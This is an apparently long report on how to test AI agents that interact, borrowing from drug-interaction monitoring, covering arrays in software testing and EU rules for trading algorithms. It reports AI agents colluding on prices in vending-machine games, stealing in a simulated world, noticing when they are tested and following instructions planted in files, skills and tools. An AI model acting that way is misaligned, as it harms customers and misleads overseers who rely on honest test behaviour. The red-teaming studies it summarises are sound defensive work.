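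Even complete reports would not give a rate of harm without a count of how often each pair was used together. Suppose regulators receive 30 reports about A with B and 10 about A with C. If A and B were used together 3 million times and A and C 20,000 times, the reported harm rates are 10 per million and 500 per million. A with C is 50 times as dangerous, but a regulator with only the reports would probably investigate A with B first.

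Drug regulators cannot get this number from their reports. Encounters between agents at least leave records, so they could in principle be counted, but the records are again scattered. A's developer may know that A handled 10 million purchases without knowing how many were from B. Estimating from market shares would be risky. If A had 20% of buyers and B had 10% of sellers, they would meet in 2% of deals only if buyers and sellers met at random. A platform that recommends B to all its customers could make the true figure many times higher.

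Whatever incident reports the law requires, someone also has to count the harmless encounters between each pair of model versions. Otherwise analysts can only compare reports with other reports, and publicity would distort those comparisons as it does for drugs. For example, journalists wrote a great deal about Claude Opus 5 after its vending-machine games, and users who read the stories might have been quicker to report a Claude agent than another company's agent that did the same thing.

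False alarms would also be a problem. Twenty-one products with three versions each form 1,890 pairs, and checking every pair for 50 types of harm would take 94,500 tests. A 2.5% error rate would produce about 2,400 false alarms, and dividing the data by instructions or tools would add more.

### Why model updates break the series

Terfenadine stayed the same molecule throughout its 13 years on the market, so all the reports on it were about the same drug. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between 16 April and 22 September 2026, one about every 53 days. If a rival released new versions equally often, halfway between Anthropic's releases, the two companies' newest models would be on the market together for about 26 days before one was superseded.

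That leaves little time to detect a rare harm. Suppose a pair of models causes serious harm once in 100,000 encounters and people report 1% of cases. Regulators would receive one report per 10 million encounters. Norén's method requires at least three reports to raise a signal, so regulators would need 30 million encounters. To reach that number in the time available, the pair would have to meet more than a million times a day. Old versions stay in use after an update, which allows more time but also spreads the encounters over more pairs.

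Pooling data from different model versions would give a larger sample, but it could combine versions that behave differently. Opus 5 colluded in every vending-machine game and Opus 5.5 in none, so a pooled rate would describe neither model. It might be better to keep versions separate by default and pool them only after they have behaved alike in the same tests. The deployer's instructions and tools would also need version numbers.

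AI testers could make up for some of this by replaying encounters between agents, which they can do as often as they like if someone saved the messages and tool results and the developers still offer the old versions. Doctors, by contrast, seldom give a patient a suspect drug again just to see whether the reaction returns, which is partly why the two montelukast cases in which it did return were valuable. Testers could run an encounter 30 times with A and B, then 30 times with another model in B's place. If the harm occurred in 20 of the first 30 runs and in none of the second 30, the cause would be clear from a single report. A's developer could then add the encounter to the tests it runs before releasing its next model.

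## How software testers cover combinations with few tests

Software testers also face more combinations than they can run. They can still test before anyone reports harm by choosing a short list of tests that includes every combination of any two or three settings. The list can be short because each test covers many of these combinations at once.

Take a program with three settings, each either off (0) or on (1). There are eight ways to set them, but four tests cover every pair of values:

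| Test | Settings A, B and C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 2 | 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 3 | 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 4 | 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Each of the last three columns contains 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the program crashes whenever A is on and C is off, test 4 will show it. A crash that needs all three settings on would go unnoticed, because no test has 111.

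### Covering arrays and interaction strength

These four tests form a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. A factor is anything the tester can vary, and t is the array's strength, which is two here. The interaction strength of a failure is the smallest number of factors that must take particular values together to cause it. NASA (2012) describes a device with a failure of interaction strength two, which occurred only when the altitude adjustment was at zero metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

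Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, use the example of a word processor with ten formatting options, such as bold and underline. Their guide comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency behind much of the research on this method. Ten options that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. Six tests cover every pair:

| Test | Options switched on (of A to J) |
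|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Test 1 has every option off. Each option is on in three of the other five tests, and no two options are on in exactly the same three. Any two sets of three tests chosen from five share at least one test, so any two options are on together in at least one test. Because the sets differ, each option is also on in at least one test where the other is off.

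Covering every triple of options takes more tests than covering every pair, but still far fewer than the 1,024 needed to try every combination. Ten on/off options contain 120 triples, and each triple can be set in eight ways, which makes 960 cases. Kuhn and colleagues give an array of 13 tests that covers them all. With 34 options there are 17 billion combinations, but 33 tests are enough to cover every triple.

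An older and stricter design, the orthogonal array, includes every combination equally often. The three-setting example is one. NIST (2019) notes that orthogonal arrays do not exist for every set of factors, whereas covering arrays always do and are never larger. Finding the smallest covering array is NP-hard, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, testers use software that finds a reasonably small one.

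### How many factors real failures need

The method is useful only if most failures have a low interaction strength. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. They compared the results with earlier studies of medical device recalls, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 NIST guide adds network security software and a module of TCAS, which warns pilots of possible collisions. The table gives the cumulative share of failures, so the second column includes the first.

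| System | One factor | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Most factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 4 |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 4 |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 6 |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 6 |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 5 |
| TCAS module | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 5 |

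The TCAS figures are weaker evidence because researchers planted those errors, as NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* notes, while the other failures occurred naturally.

No failure in any of these studies needed more than six factors. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had still not seen one that needed seven, and NIST's *Our Research Program* still gives six as the maximum after thousands of failure reports. One reason may be that programs seldom check many conditions together. In a sample of 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on one or two.

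However, only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had records detailed enough to count the conditions. A failure that needs five conditions is presumably harder to reproduce and describe than one that needs a single condition, so the recalls left out may have involved more conditions. The browser and server counts may be too high, because the researchers counted a condition when a report did not make clear whether it was necessary. Some of the six-factor failures may therefore have needed fewer factors.

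A tester also can't know in advance which row of the table a new program will resemble. Testing all pairs would have exposed 97% of the medical device failures but only 62% of the network security software failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance, but says even this may miss some defects.

### Whether covering arrays beat random tests

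Testing all pairs became popular long before anyone had much data on larger combinations. Bach and Schroeder (2006), in *Pairwise Testing*, called it "a best practice that isn't". Bach likes combinatorial testing in general but objects to the hype about pairs. A tester writing for DevelopSense, a website about software testing, compares the paper's effect to an earthquake. The tester also recalls a troubled project where time spent planning tests would have been better spent using the product and watching what it did.

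Another objection, which is easier to measure, is that random tests may do just as well as covering arrays. In *Combinatorial and Random Testing Effectiveness for a Grid Computer Simulator*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that Bach and Schroeder found no significant difference between the two methods, while several other teams found that covering arrays detected more faults. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei then compared the methods on a program with 14 settings that simulates a network of computers. They looked for deadlocks, in which parts of the network wait for one another indefinitely. They repeated the comparison for simulations of five lengths, so the table gives ranges.

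| What the array covered | Tests | Deadlocks found by the array | Average found by as many random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 0 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All triples | 161 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| All combinations of four | 752 | 14 | 10.1 to 13.3 |

Random tests did better than the pairwise array, about as well as the array for triples and worse than the array for combinations of four. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the random tests beat the pairwise array because they happened to include more combinations of four and five settings. An array that covers all pairs in very few tests has less room for these larger combinations, so the smallest array is not always the best.

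They also offer an explanation for the critics' results. When settings are only on or off, a random list of the same length as the array typically covers 94% to 99% of the combinations, and 16 of the 18 settings in one of Schroeder's two programs were of this kind. When each setting has ten values, a random list covers only 82% to 90% of the pairs. Covering everything with random tests takes, on average, three to four times as many tests as the array.

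This only partly answers the critics, because a pairwise array can still do worse than a random list of tests. But the tester knows exactly what an array has covered, whereas a random list leaves gaps that someone has to look for. That matters if the tester has to tell a regulator which pairs of agents were tested together.

### Why many products are harder than many settings

The number of tests in a good covering array is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of factors, v is the number of values each can take and t is the strength. Kuhn and colleagues published the sizes their software produced:

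| What the array covers | 10 factors, 2 values | 25 factors, 2 values | 10 factors, 10 values | 25 factors, 10 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10 | 12 | 172 | 229 |
| All triples | 20 | 30 | 2,367 | 3,823 |
| All combinations of four | 42 | 74 | 29,231 | 54,856 |

The software used ten tests to cover every pair of values among ten on-off settings, though six are enough, so these arrays are not the smallest possible. Even so, going from 10 factors to 25 always less than doubles the number of tests, while going from two values per factor to ten multiplies it by at least 17.

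Adding options requires few extra tests because the new options can share existing ones. The six-test array for ten options gives each option a different set of three tests out of five. With 12 tests, each option can have a different set of six out of 11. There are 462 such sets, so doubling the number of tests raises the number of options from 10 to 462.

Extra values require many more tests because each test can give a factor only one value. Two factors with v values each have v² pairs of values, and each test contains one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least v² tests. By the same argument, covering all combinations of values for t factors takes at least vᵗ tests.

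In tests of AI agents, the products are values that a factor can take. If one factor is the buyer's product and another is the seller's, and there are 21 products, covering every pairing takes at least 21² = 441 runs, including those in which a product deals with a copy of itself. With three versions of each product, the minimum is 63² = 3,969 runs.

Deployers can choose among five sets of instructions, four sets of tools and two harnesses on each side, which brings the number of possible combinations to 705,600. Even so, the same 441 runs can cover every pair of values if they are suitably arranged. Each product is the buyer in 21 of those runs, enough to try it with every set of instructions, every set of tools and both harnesses. But if a failure occurs only with a particular buyer, a particular seller and particular instructions, covering every such combination takes at least 21 × 21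 × 5 = 2,205 runs.

### Testing 21 products in 21 groups

The v² minimum assumes that each run contains one buyer and one seller, but a simulated market can hold more agents. If five products share a market, a single run contains ten pairs, so 21 runs could in principle cover all 210 pairs of different products.

The projective plane of order 4 is a structure of 21 points and 21 lines, with five points on each line, in which any two points share exactly one line. If each point is a product and each line is a group of products tested together, 21 groups of five cover every pair of the 21 products exactly once.

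To build the groups, number the products from 0 to 20. The first group is 0, 1, 4, 14 and 16. Add 1 to every number to get the next group, going back to 0 after 20, and continue until there are 21 groups. Product 0 appears in five of them:

| Group | Products that product 0 meets |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4, 14, 16 | 1, 4, 14, 16 |
| 0, 5, 6, 9, 19 | 5, 6, 9, 19 |
| 0, 2, 7, 8, 11 | 2, 7, 8, 11 |
| 0, 10, 12, 17, 18 | 10, 12, 17, 18 |
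| 0, 3, 13, 15, 20 | 3, 13, 15, 20 |

The last column contains each of the other 20 products once. The same is true for every product, because the differences between numbers in the first group, counted in both directions around the circle of 21, include each number from 1 to 20 exactly once.

Replacing 210 separate pairs with 21 groups of five cuts the number of runs to a tenth, but it cuts the cost only to a quarter if each agent costs the same in either kind of run. This is because the pairs require running 420 agents and the groups require 105. A group run tests a pair only if those two agents exchange messages, so the tester should check the logs and run another test for any pair that did not.

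Buyer and seller roles further reduce how much testing this saves. Product A buying from product B is a different test from B buying from A, so there are 420 cases. In a group with two buyers and three sellers, only six of the 20 possible buyer–seller cases occur. The tester can cover them all by running each group four times and having each product buy in a different pair of those runs. Any two products then meet in one run where the first buys and the second sells, and in another where they swap. This takes 84 runs and 420 agents, half as many agents as 420 separate deals would need.

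### How one agent can hide another's fault

In a group, one agent can also conceal a problem between two others. Kuhn and colleagues show how this happens in ordinary software, using a short program with an error that appears only when settings C and D are both on. If A and B are also both on, the program never reaches the faulty line, so a test with all four on passes. Pairwise tests may miss such an error, even though they include C and D together.

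In a market, a seller that refuses to join a cartel and undercuts everyone could also cause two other sellers to give up on fixing prices, even if they would readily do so without it. The tester would then record no collusion and would not test that pair again, because each pair meets in only one group.

If one of the 21 products has this effect, it has a 3 in 19 chance (16%) of being in the group where a given pair of colluders meets. If five products have it, the chance that at least one of them is in that group rises to 62%. It is quite possible that five would, since many products run on the same few models.

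Renumbering the products at random and running a second set of 21 groups tests every pair again alongside different products. The chance of missing a colluding pair both times falls to about 2.5% if one other product masks the collusion when it is in the same group, but it is still 39% if five do. Testing the most worrying pairs separately, without other agents, would work better.

The second set of groups also helps identify which products cause harm. A product that causes harm whatever it is grouped with should do so in all five of its groups. Harm in just one group suggests that a particular pair is responsible, but the group contains ten pairs, and no other group in the same set can rule any of them out because each pair appears only once. If the pair causes harm again after the renumbering, there is a 58% chance that the two harmful groups share only those two products. Otherwise, a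 few separate runs can identify the pair. The cause could also be a combination of three products, but the design is not meant to find these and includes only 210 of the 1,330 possible triples.

### Harness and model combinations in practice

A product is itself a combination of a harness and a model, although the discussion so far has treated it as one fixed value. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTS4D*, tested whether the two can be judged separately. They paired four harnesses (Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex) with five models (Qwen3.7-Plus, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5), which gave 20 configurations. They ran each configuration on the same 328 office tasks, in which an attacker had planted harmful content in places such as a file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. Of the 6,560 runs, 68% produced a sign of unsafe behaviour that the researchers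 had specified beforehand.

The safest harness depended on the model. OpenClaw had the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour with DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen, and Hermes had the lowest with GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Qwen, however, was the safest model in all four harnesses, with unsafe behaviour in 58% to 64% of the runs in which the agent encountered the planted content. Zhou and colleagues ran each case only once per configuration, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

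This evidence concerns deliberate attacks on single agents, not accidents between agents, but it still supports including the harness as a factor in any test plan.

The study ran every configuration on every case. A covering array, which includes every pair of values in at least one run, would have been much shorter. The cases vary in where the harmful content enters (six ways), how it tries to influence the agent (six) and what harm it aims at (nine), so covering every pair, including harnesses and models, takes at least 54 runs. But so few runs would show little more than that failures exist. When two thirds of all runs fail, a deployer mainly wants to know which configurations fail less often, and that requires many runs of each.

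### Assumptions that fail for AI agents

Covering arrays work best for software that always gives the same output for the same input, because one test then shows whether a combination fails. Agents' behaviour varies from run to run, so each group needs repeated runs. At 30 runs each, the 21 groups take 630 runs. The tester can vary the instructions, tools and scenarios between runs, which covers more combinations without adding runs. But a harm that depends on one set of instructions would then have fewer chances to appear.

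Randomness also undermines the usual way of tracing a failure. A single test with 20 settings contains 4,845 combinations of four settings, any of which might have caused the failure. Software testers rule out every combination that also appears in a passing test. But a test of agents can pass by chance even when it includes a harmful combination, so the tester has to compare rates of harm instead, which takes far more runs.

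Software testers also need a way to decide whether each test passed, which they call the oracle problem. The easiest check is whether the program crashed. A better one is to build checks into the code for conditions that must always hold, an approach that found 80% to 90% of the errors in a study of smart cards. This method suits some harms between agents, since a script can compare a payment with the buyer's budget or a refund with the shop's policy. Collusion is harder to check because prices can match for innocent reasons. Completing the task doesn't show that a run was safe. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 97% of the unsafe runs still produced the required work.

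Testers must also choose which values to test. A flow rate, for example, can be any number in a range, so testers divide the range into classes and assume that one value from each class can represent the rest. Kuhn and colleagues consider this reasonable for many programs if the classes are well chosen. It is much less clear how to divide up all the messages that a customer's agent might write to a shop's agent.

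Zhou and colleagues' results show that treating hidden instructions as a single class of input, though plausible, can mislead testers. Agents that encountered hidden instructions in a "skill", an add-on package that tells an agent how to do something, behaved unsafely 99% of the time. When the instructions came through an external tool service, the figure was 47%. A tester who tried only the tool service would have badly underestimated the danger.

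The order of events matters too. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned in 2004 that the method might work less well for software that depends on complicated sequences of events. NIST has since developed arrays that cover different orders of events, but these work better for a short list of known events than for a simulated year of 3,000 messages.

No one seems to have recorded how many factors must combine to cause failures between agents. Kade's thefts in Emergence World may have depended on four factors: the model, the role, a neighbour who set fires and a shortage of credits. It took only two conflicting conventions for the driving models to block an emergency vehicle. Testers could start a record by replaying known incidents, changing one factor at a time and counting those that must stay the same for the harm to recur. If most incidents needed only two or three factors, covering arrays would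 be a good basis for test plans. Until such a record exists, applying the limit of six factors observed in ordinary software to agents is only a guess.

### Searching for failures with feedback

A tester can also use the results of earlier tests to choose what to try next. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *X-AgentRed* to find harm that arises when one personal agent combines several online services. Their simulated environment had 30 services, including email, shopping and banking, with 914 tools in total. The user's requests were always harmless. For example, an agent asked to send a weekly report to a contact might email an internal document to someone outside the company.

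The method starts with a map of the tools. A language model examines what each tool does and needs, then links one tool to another if the first can supply something the second needs. For instance, creating a document makes it possible to share one. The map has 29,367 links, about 3.5% of all possible ordered pairs of tools, so it rules out most combinations before testing begins.

The search then picks a tool that could cause harm and works backwards along the links to build a sequence of up to 12 steps. The language model turns this sequence into a realistic situation, and the agent under test tries to carry out the request. If harm results, the search swaps some less important tools for others nearby on the map to find related failures. If the agent gets stuck, the search identifies what was missing and rebuilds the earlier steps.

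Jung and colleagues generated 250 situations for each of four models. They compared the results with those of STAC and TRACE, two earlier methods that use a language model to propose the sequences.

| | X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations that led to harm | 19.2% | 10.5% | 2.7% |
| Tools used at least once | 41.5% | 13.9% | 23.7% |

Feedback accounts for only part of the advantage. Sequences drawn at random from the map caused harm 18.0% of the time, well above the rate for either earlier method. Variations on sequences that had caused harm did so 27.7% of the time, compared with 15.5% for repaired versions of sequences that had failed. These figures are approximate because each method had only one run per model. They also come from situations designed to go wrong, so they are not estimates of how often agents cause harm in normal use.

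The successful sequences typically had eight or nine planned steps, more than the six factors seen in ordinary software. Some of these steps may have been unnecessary, since harm often still occurred when the search replaced part of the sequence.

These tests also face the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding whether a test's outcome is correct. Two language models judged every run, and a run counted as harmful only if both agreed. Counting a run as harmful when either judge said so would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points, as much as the differences between many of the models tested. Anyone comparing agents this way should choose the judging rule in advance and publish the results under both rules.

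This kind of search finds failures faster than a fixed list, but it gives much weaker evidence of what is safe. After 250 situations per model, more than half of the tools had not been used, so many pairs had never appeared together. Running the 21 groups would at least test every pair of products together. For a new agent, a developer could first run the groups that include it, then use a feedback search on the pairs that came closest to causing harm, such as those in which one agent proposed a cartel and the other hesitated before refusing.

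## How trading venues require rival firms' algorithms to be tested

Stock and futures exchanges already host trading algorithms from competing firms. The algorithms trade with one another, while each firm keeps its strategy secret from the others. EU law requires firms to test their algorithms before using them and gives the exchange a role in the testing. The law calls exchanges and similar markets trading venues, and the firms that trade on them are their members.

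### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report at length and adds an analysis of the trades.

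At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast and hold few positions for long, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought E-minis and sold shares of companies in the index, which spread the selling to the stock market.

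In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy E-minis fell to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's system then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price began to recover after that, but many individual securities kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

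The selling program followed its instructions, and the official account describes no malfunction in it. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before, although slower market makers did not. The harm came largely from the combination of the selling program and the other traders. Because of the volume target, the fund would sell twice as fast if other programs doubled the volume by passing contracts among themselves. The high-frequency traders and market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Testing the selling program against a recording of an ordinary day would have missed both problems, because the traders in a recording do not react to the program's sales.

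### What a firm must do before using an algorithm

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets the testing rules for firms. These rules have applied since January 2018 and exempt algorithms that only decide what to buy or sell and leave a person to place the order.

Article 5 requires a firm to set out how it develops and tests algorithms. A person chosen by senior management must approve each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm's methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading (roughly, a breakdown of normal pricing, as in the flash crash). The firm must also record every material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it.

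Article 6 requires conformance testing, which checks that the algorithm and the venue's system communicate properly, for example that the algorithm reads the venue's market data correctly. The firm repeats this test before a material update and whenever the venue materially changes its system.

Article 7 requires firms to run their tests for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading in an environment separate from live trading. A firm can use its own environment or one from a venue or software vendor, but it remains fully responsible for the testing.

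Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before an algorithm's first live use. These cover how many securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and how many venues it uses. The European Commission expects cautious limits even for an algorithm that has already run successfully on another venue. This is sensible because the algorithm will meet different traders there.

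The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, has since tried to clarify when a firm must test again. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. Its examples include retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside data provider. The briefing also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

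Firms also disagree about what counts as a strategy. Some treat trading across many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others claim to have thousands. Firms with the broader definition may test too little, and neither approach lets a regulator compare firms or trace bad behaviour to its source. The briefing defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a particular trading objective and produces behaviour a supervisor can observe. The briefing is guidance and does not bind firms or regulators.

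### What the venue provides and who knows what

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets the corresponding rules for venues. Article 9 requires each venue to provide an environment for conformance testing and to make its members use it. The venue gives the results only to the member concerned.

Article 10 requires members to certify, before they deploy or substantially update an algorithm, that they have tested it to avoid disorderly trading, and to explain how they tested it. The venue must give members either a simulation that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or a set of testing symbols, which are dummy securities that members can trade for practice.

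However, members do not have to use either facility. The European Commission considers a member's declaration sufficient and does not require the venue to check whether the tests were adequate or review their results. Members therefore only have to take a test of basic functions at the venue, and can run the test for harm to the market entirely in-house.

| Who | What they have or can obtain |
|---|---|
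| The firm | Its code, strategy, test results and record of changes |
| The venue | Conformance results, the member's certificate and explanation, and every order the member sends |
| The regulator | The firm's test documents, and order records from high-frequency traders |
| The public | The venue's general policies on limits, halts and cancelled trades |

This arrangement protects trade secrets well, because rivals learn nothing from a firm's tests and the venue can admit an algorithm without seeing its code. A firm that submits a false certificate takes some risk, because a regulator can compare the certificate with the firm's own documents. The venue can also ask members about their controls, and it must have procedures for suspending or expelling members that break its conditions.

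Regulators can also see who traded with whom. The CFTC's data for the flash crash identified the buying and selling accounts in every E-mini trade, while the public saw only prices and quantities. Even with this data, the investigation took nearly five months, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September. In the EU, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order. Companies that run AI agents would need a similar record to report harmful encounters properly.

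### Limits, kill switches and trading halts

The two regulations also require safeguards during live trading. Firms and venues each run most of these safeguards, so a second check remains if the first one fails.

| Safeguard | Who operates it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Firm and venue | Blocks orders outside a set price range |
| Maximum order size | Firm and venue | Blocks unusually large orders |
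| Message limit | Firm and venue | Caps how many orders or messages a firm can send |
| Repeat limit | Firm | Switches a strategy off after a set number of executions, until a person restarts it |
| Kill switch | Firm and venue | Cancels a firm's outstanding orders |
| Real-time alert | Firm and venue | Warns staff within five seconds of a problem |
| Trading halt | Venue | Stops or restricts trading when prices move sharply |

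Some of these controls might have reduced the damage in 2010. The selling program ignored price, but a firm's price collar must now limit prices both for each order and over a period of time. A size limit could also have helped, but only if it applied to the whole sale, because a program can split a huge order into thousands of small ones that each look normal. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the original order as well as to its pieces.

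The five-second pause in the E-mini is encouraging evidence for trading halts. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders but no trades took place, which gave buyers time to return. The timing makes it likely that the pause caused the recovery, though one episode cannot prove it. Some individual shares and funds kept falling despite the pause.

EU law now deals more directly with trouble that spreads between venues. When an important venue for a security halts trading, it must be able to notify regulators so that they can decide whether to halt trading elsewhere. After the 2022 energy crisis, legislators also required venues to publish the circumstances that led to a halt. In April 2025, ESMA proposed detailed rules that would let venues choose between halts and price collars. Venues would normally have to compare prices with both a fixed reference price and one that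 moves with the market. The Commission had three months to endorse the proposal, according to the law firm Linklaters in *ESMA finalises rules on SI notification, the volume cap and circuit breakers*. The EU's legal database still listed the 2017 venue rules as in force in September 2026.

### Whether the tests catch interactions

Neither regulation requires a venue to run rival firms' algorithms together before release. Several members might happen to trade a testing symbol at the same time, but they don't have to. Venues regularly simulate their members' activity in stress tests, but they do this to check whether their own systems can cope. The certificate covers only how one algorithm reacts to conditions that could make a market disorderly.

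Three truthful certificates can therefore add up to a dangerous market. Suppose that some outside news pushes a price down by 1%, and that an algorithm responds to every 1% fall by selling enough to push the price down another 0.4%. It then reacts to its own effect, adding 0.16%, then 0.064% and so on. If several algorithms do this and their effects add, the result is:

total fall = initial fall / (1 − sum of the algorithms' responses)

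| Identical algorithms in the market | Sum of responses | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 1.7% |
| Two | 0.8 | 5% |
| Three | 1.2 | Continues until something stops it |

One algorithm adds 0.67 percentage points to the initial fall, so two would produce a total fall of 2.3% if their effects added up. The actual fall is more than twice that, because each algorithm also reacts to the other's selling. A firm that tested its algorithm alone would see a fall of 1.7% and could reasonably certify it as safe.

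A venue could find this problem without seeing anyone's code. Each firm would measure its algorithm's response in the venue's standard simulation and report it as a single number, and the venue would add up the results. Drug companies similarly measure their own drugs and use a formula to predict the interaction. But an algorithm's response depends on how many buyers are present. A sale that moves the price by 0.4% in a busy market could move it far more when most buy orders have disappeared, as they had by 2:45 p.m. in the flash crash. The venue would therefore need measurements in thin markets too, and should occasionally run real algorithms together to check the sums.

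### What evidence there is that the duty works

There is little evidence that the testing duty prevents disruptions. ESMA reports that the scope, frequency and intensity of testing vary significantly across the industry. Some of this variation is intentional, since a firm with simple algorithms needs fewer tests. But when ESMA (2026) announced the briefing, it listed testing among the areas where national regulators' practices had diverged. Two firms with the same certificate may therefore have done very different amounts of testing.

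The rules did not prevent another flash crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, more than four years after they took effect. In response, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls, such as price collars and order-size limits, in 2024. They found that most firms used these controls, but practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA now tells firms that no trader must be able to override a hard limit alone. The review concentrated on mistaken orders, which testing before release does little to prevent because an algorithm that passes every test can still be given a wrong instruction.

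Counting how often firms find and fix a dangerous algorithm during testing would be a better measure of whether the tests work than counting market disruptions. A crash can happen even if the tests have prevented others, and disruptions could fall because of the order limits and kill switches that the same regulations introduced. Regulators could count these fixes using the test documents that firms already keep, and publish the total without naming anyone.

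### What AI agents could borrow

For testers of AI agents, the main advantage of a shared environment is that they can test each product against it instead of against every rival. Testing 21 products once each in a common simulation takes 21 tests, compared with 210 for testing every pair. The advantage shrinks if agents work on many platforms and need a separate test for each, much as EU trading firms must adapt their tests to each venue. With ten platforms, the total would again be 210. A shared environment also reveals only the interactions that its simulated participants can provoke.

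The rules on responsibility would also transfer fairly easily to AI agents. A trading firm that uses someone else's algorithm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules, and ESMA expects the firm's contract with the supplier to give it enough information to comply. Under similar rules, the deployer would have to certify the finished agent, including its instructions and tools, and the model's developer would have a commercial reason to supply test results. The definition of a material change would suit agents too. A new model version would clearly require another test, as would a series of small edits to the instructions that together could change the agent's behaviour.

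Other parts depend on conditions that often don't hold for AI agents. A trading venue can refuse entry to a member that has not tested its algorithm, but nobody has that power over two agents that meet by email or on the open web. A large shopping platform comes closer to having it, because it can decide which outside agents may buy there and require a certificate from their deployers. Such platforms could also host joint testing.

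Trading algorithms are also limited to submitting, changing and cancelling orders, each with a price and a quantity, so a computer can check every order before it takes effect. A shop's agent can write anything to a customer's agent, and no simple limit will catch a false claim about the refund policy. Refund payments are much easier to control, because a deployer could cap the value of each one, limit the number per hour and switch the agent off after repeated refunds until a person has looked at them. These limits would work even if nobody had tested that pair of agents.

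Disorderly trading is also easy to measure, because prices and orders are visible within seconds, but many harms between agents are harder to measure. A cartel like those in the vending-machine simulations could keep prices stable, so a test for disorder would not detect it. Financial regulation has the same gap. EU firms must monitor their live orders and transactions for signs of market manipulation, but the certificate that members give before releasing an algorithm covers only disorderly trading.

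A conventional trading algorithm also follows the same rules in a simulation as in the live market, whereas some AI agents notice that they are in a test. This difference may not last, because ESMA notes that some firms now use neural networks and generative AI to produce the signals that their trading systems act on, often with no human intervention. The EU's rules for trading algorithms do not specifically mention AI, and the EU AI Act does not currently classify its use in algorithmic trading as high-risk. ESMA advises firms to cover AI in their yearly reviews and to allow for it when they set order limits.

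## What AI developers have shared with each other and why they hold back

The law requires trading firms to test their algorithms, but AI developers have tested one another's models only voluntarily. The best-known case is from summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI (2025) published its half of the results on 27 August. It had tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six were already public. OpenAI used Anthropic's public API, a paid service that lets customers' software send messages to models on Anthropic's servers. It therefore didn't need the models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run a copy. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because they would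 have interfered with the tests.

| Area | What the tests looked for | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a user can override the instructions that rank above the user's own | Slightly better than o3 when instructions conflicted |
| Jailbreaking | Whether a user can get around the safeguards trained into the model | Worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Hallucination | Whether the model states false facts | Refused up to 70% of questions, and had low accuracy on the rest |
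| Scheming | Whether the model deceives people or works against them | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best overall |

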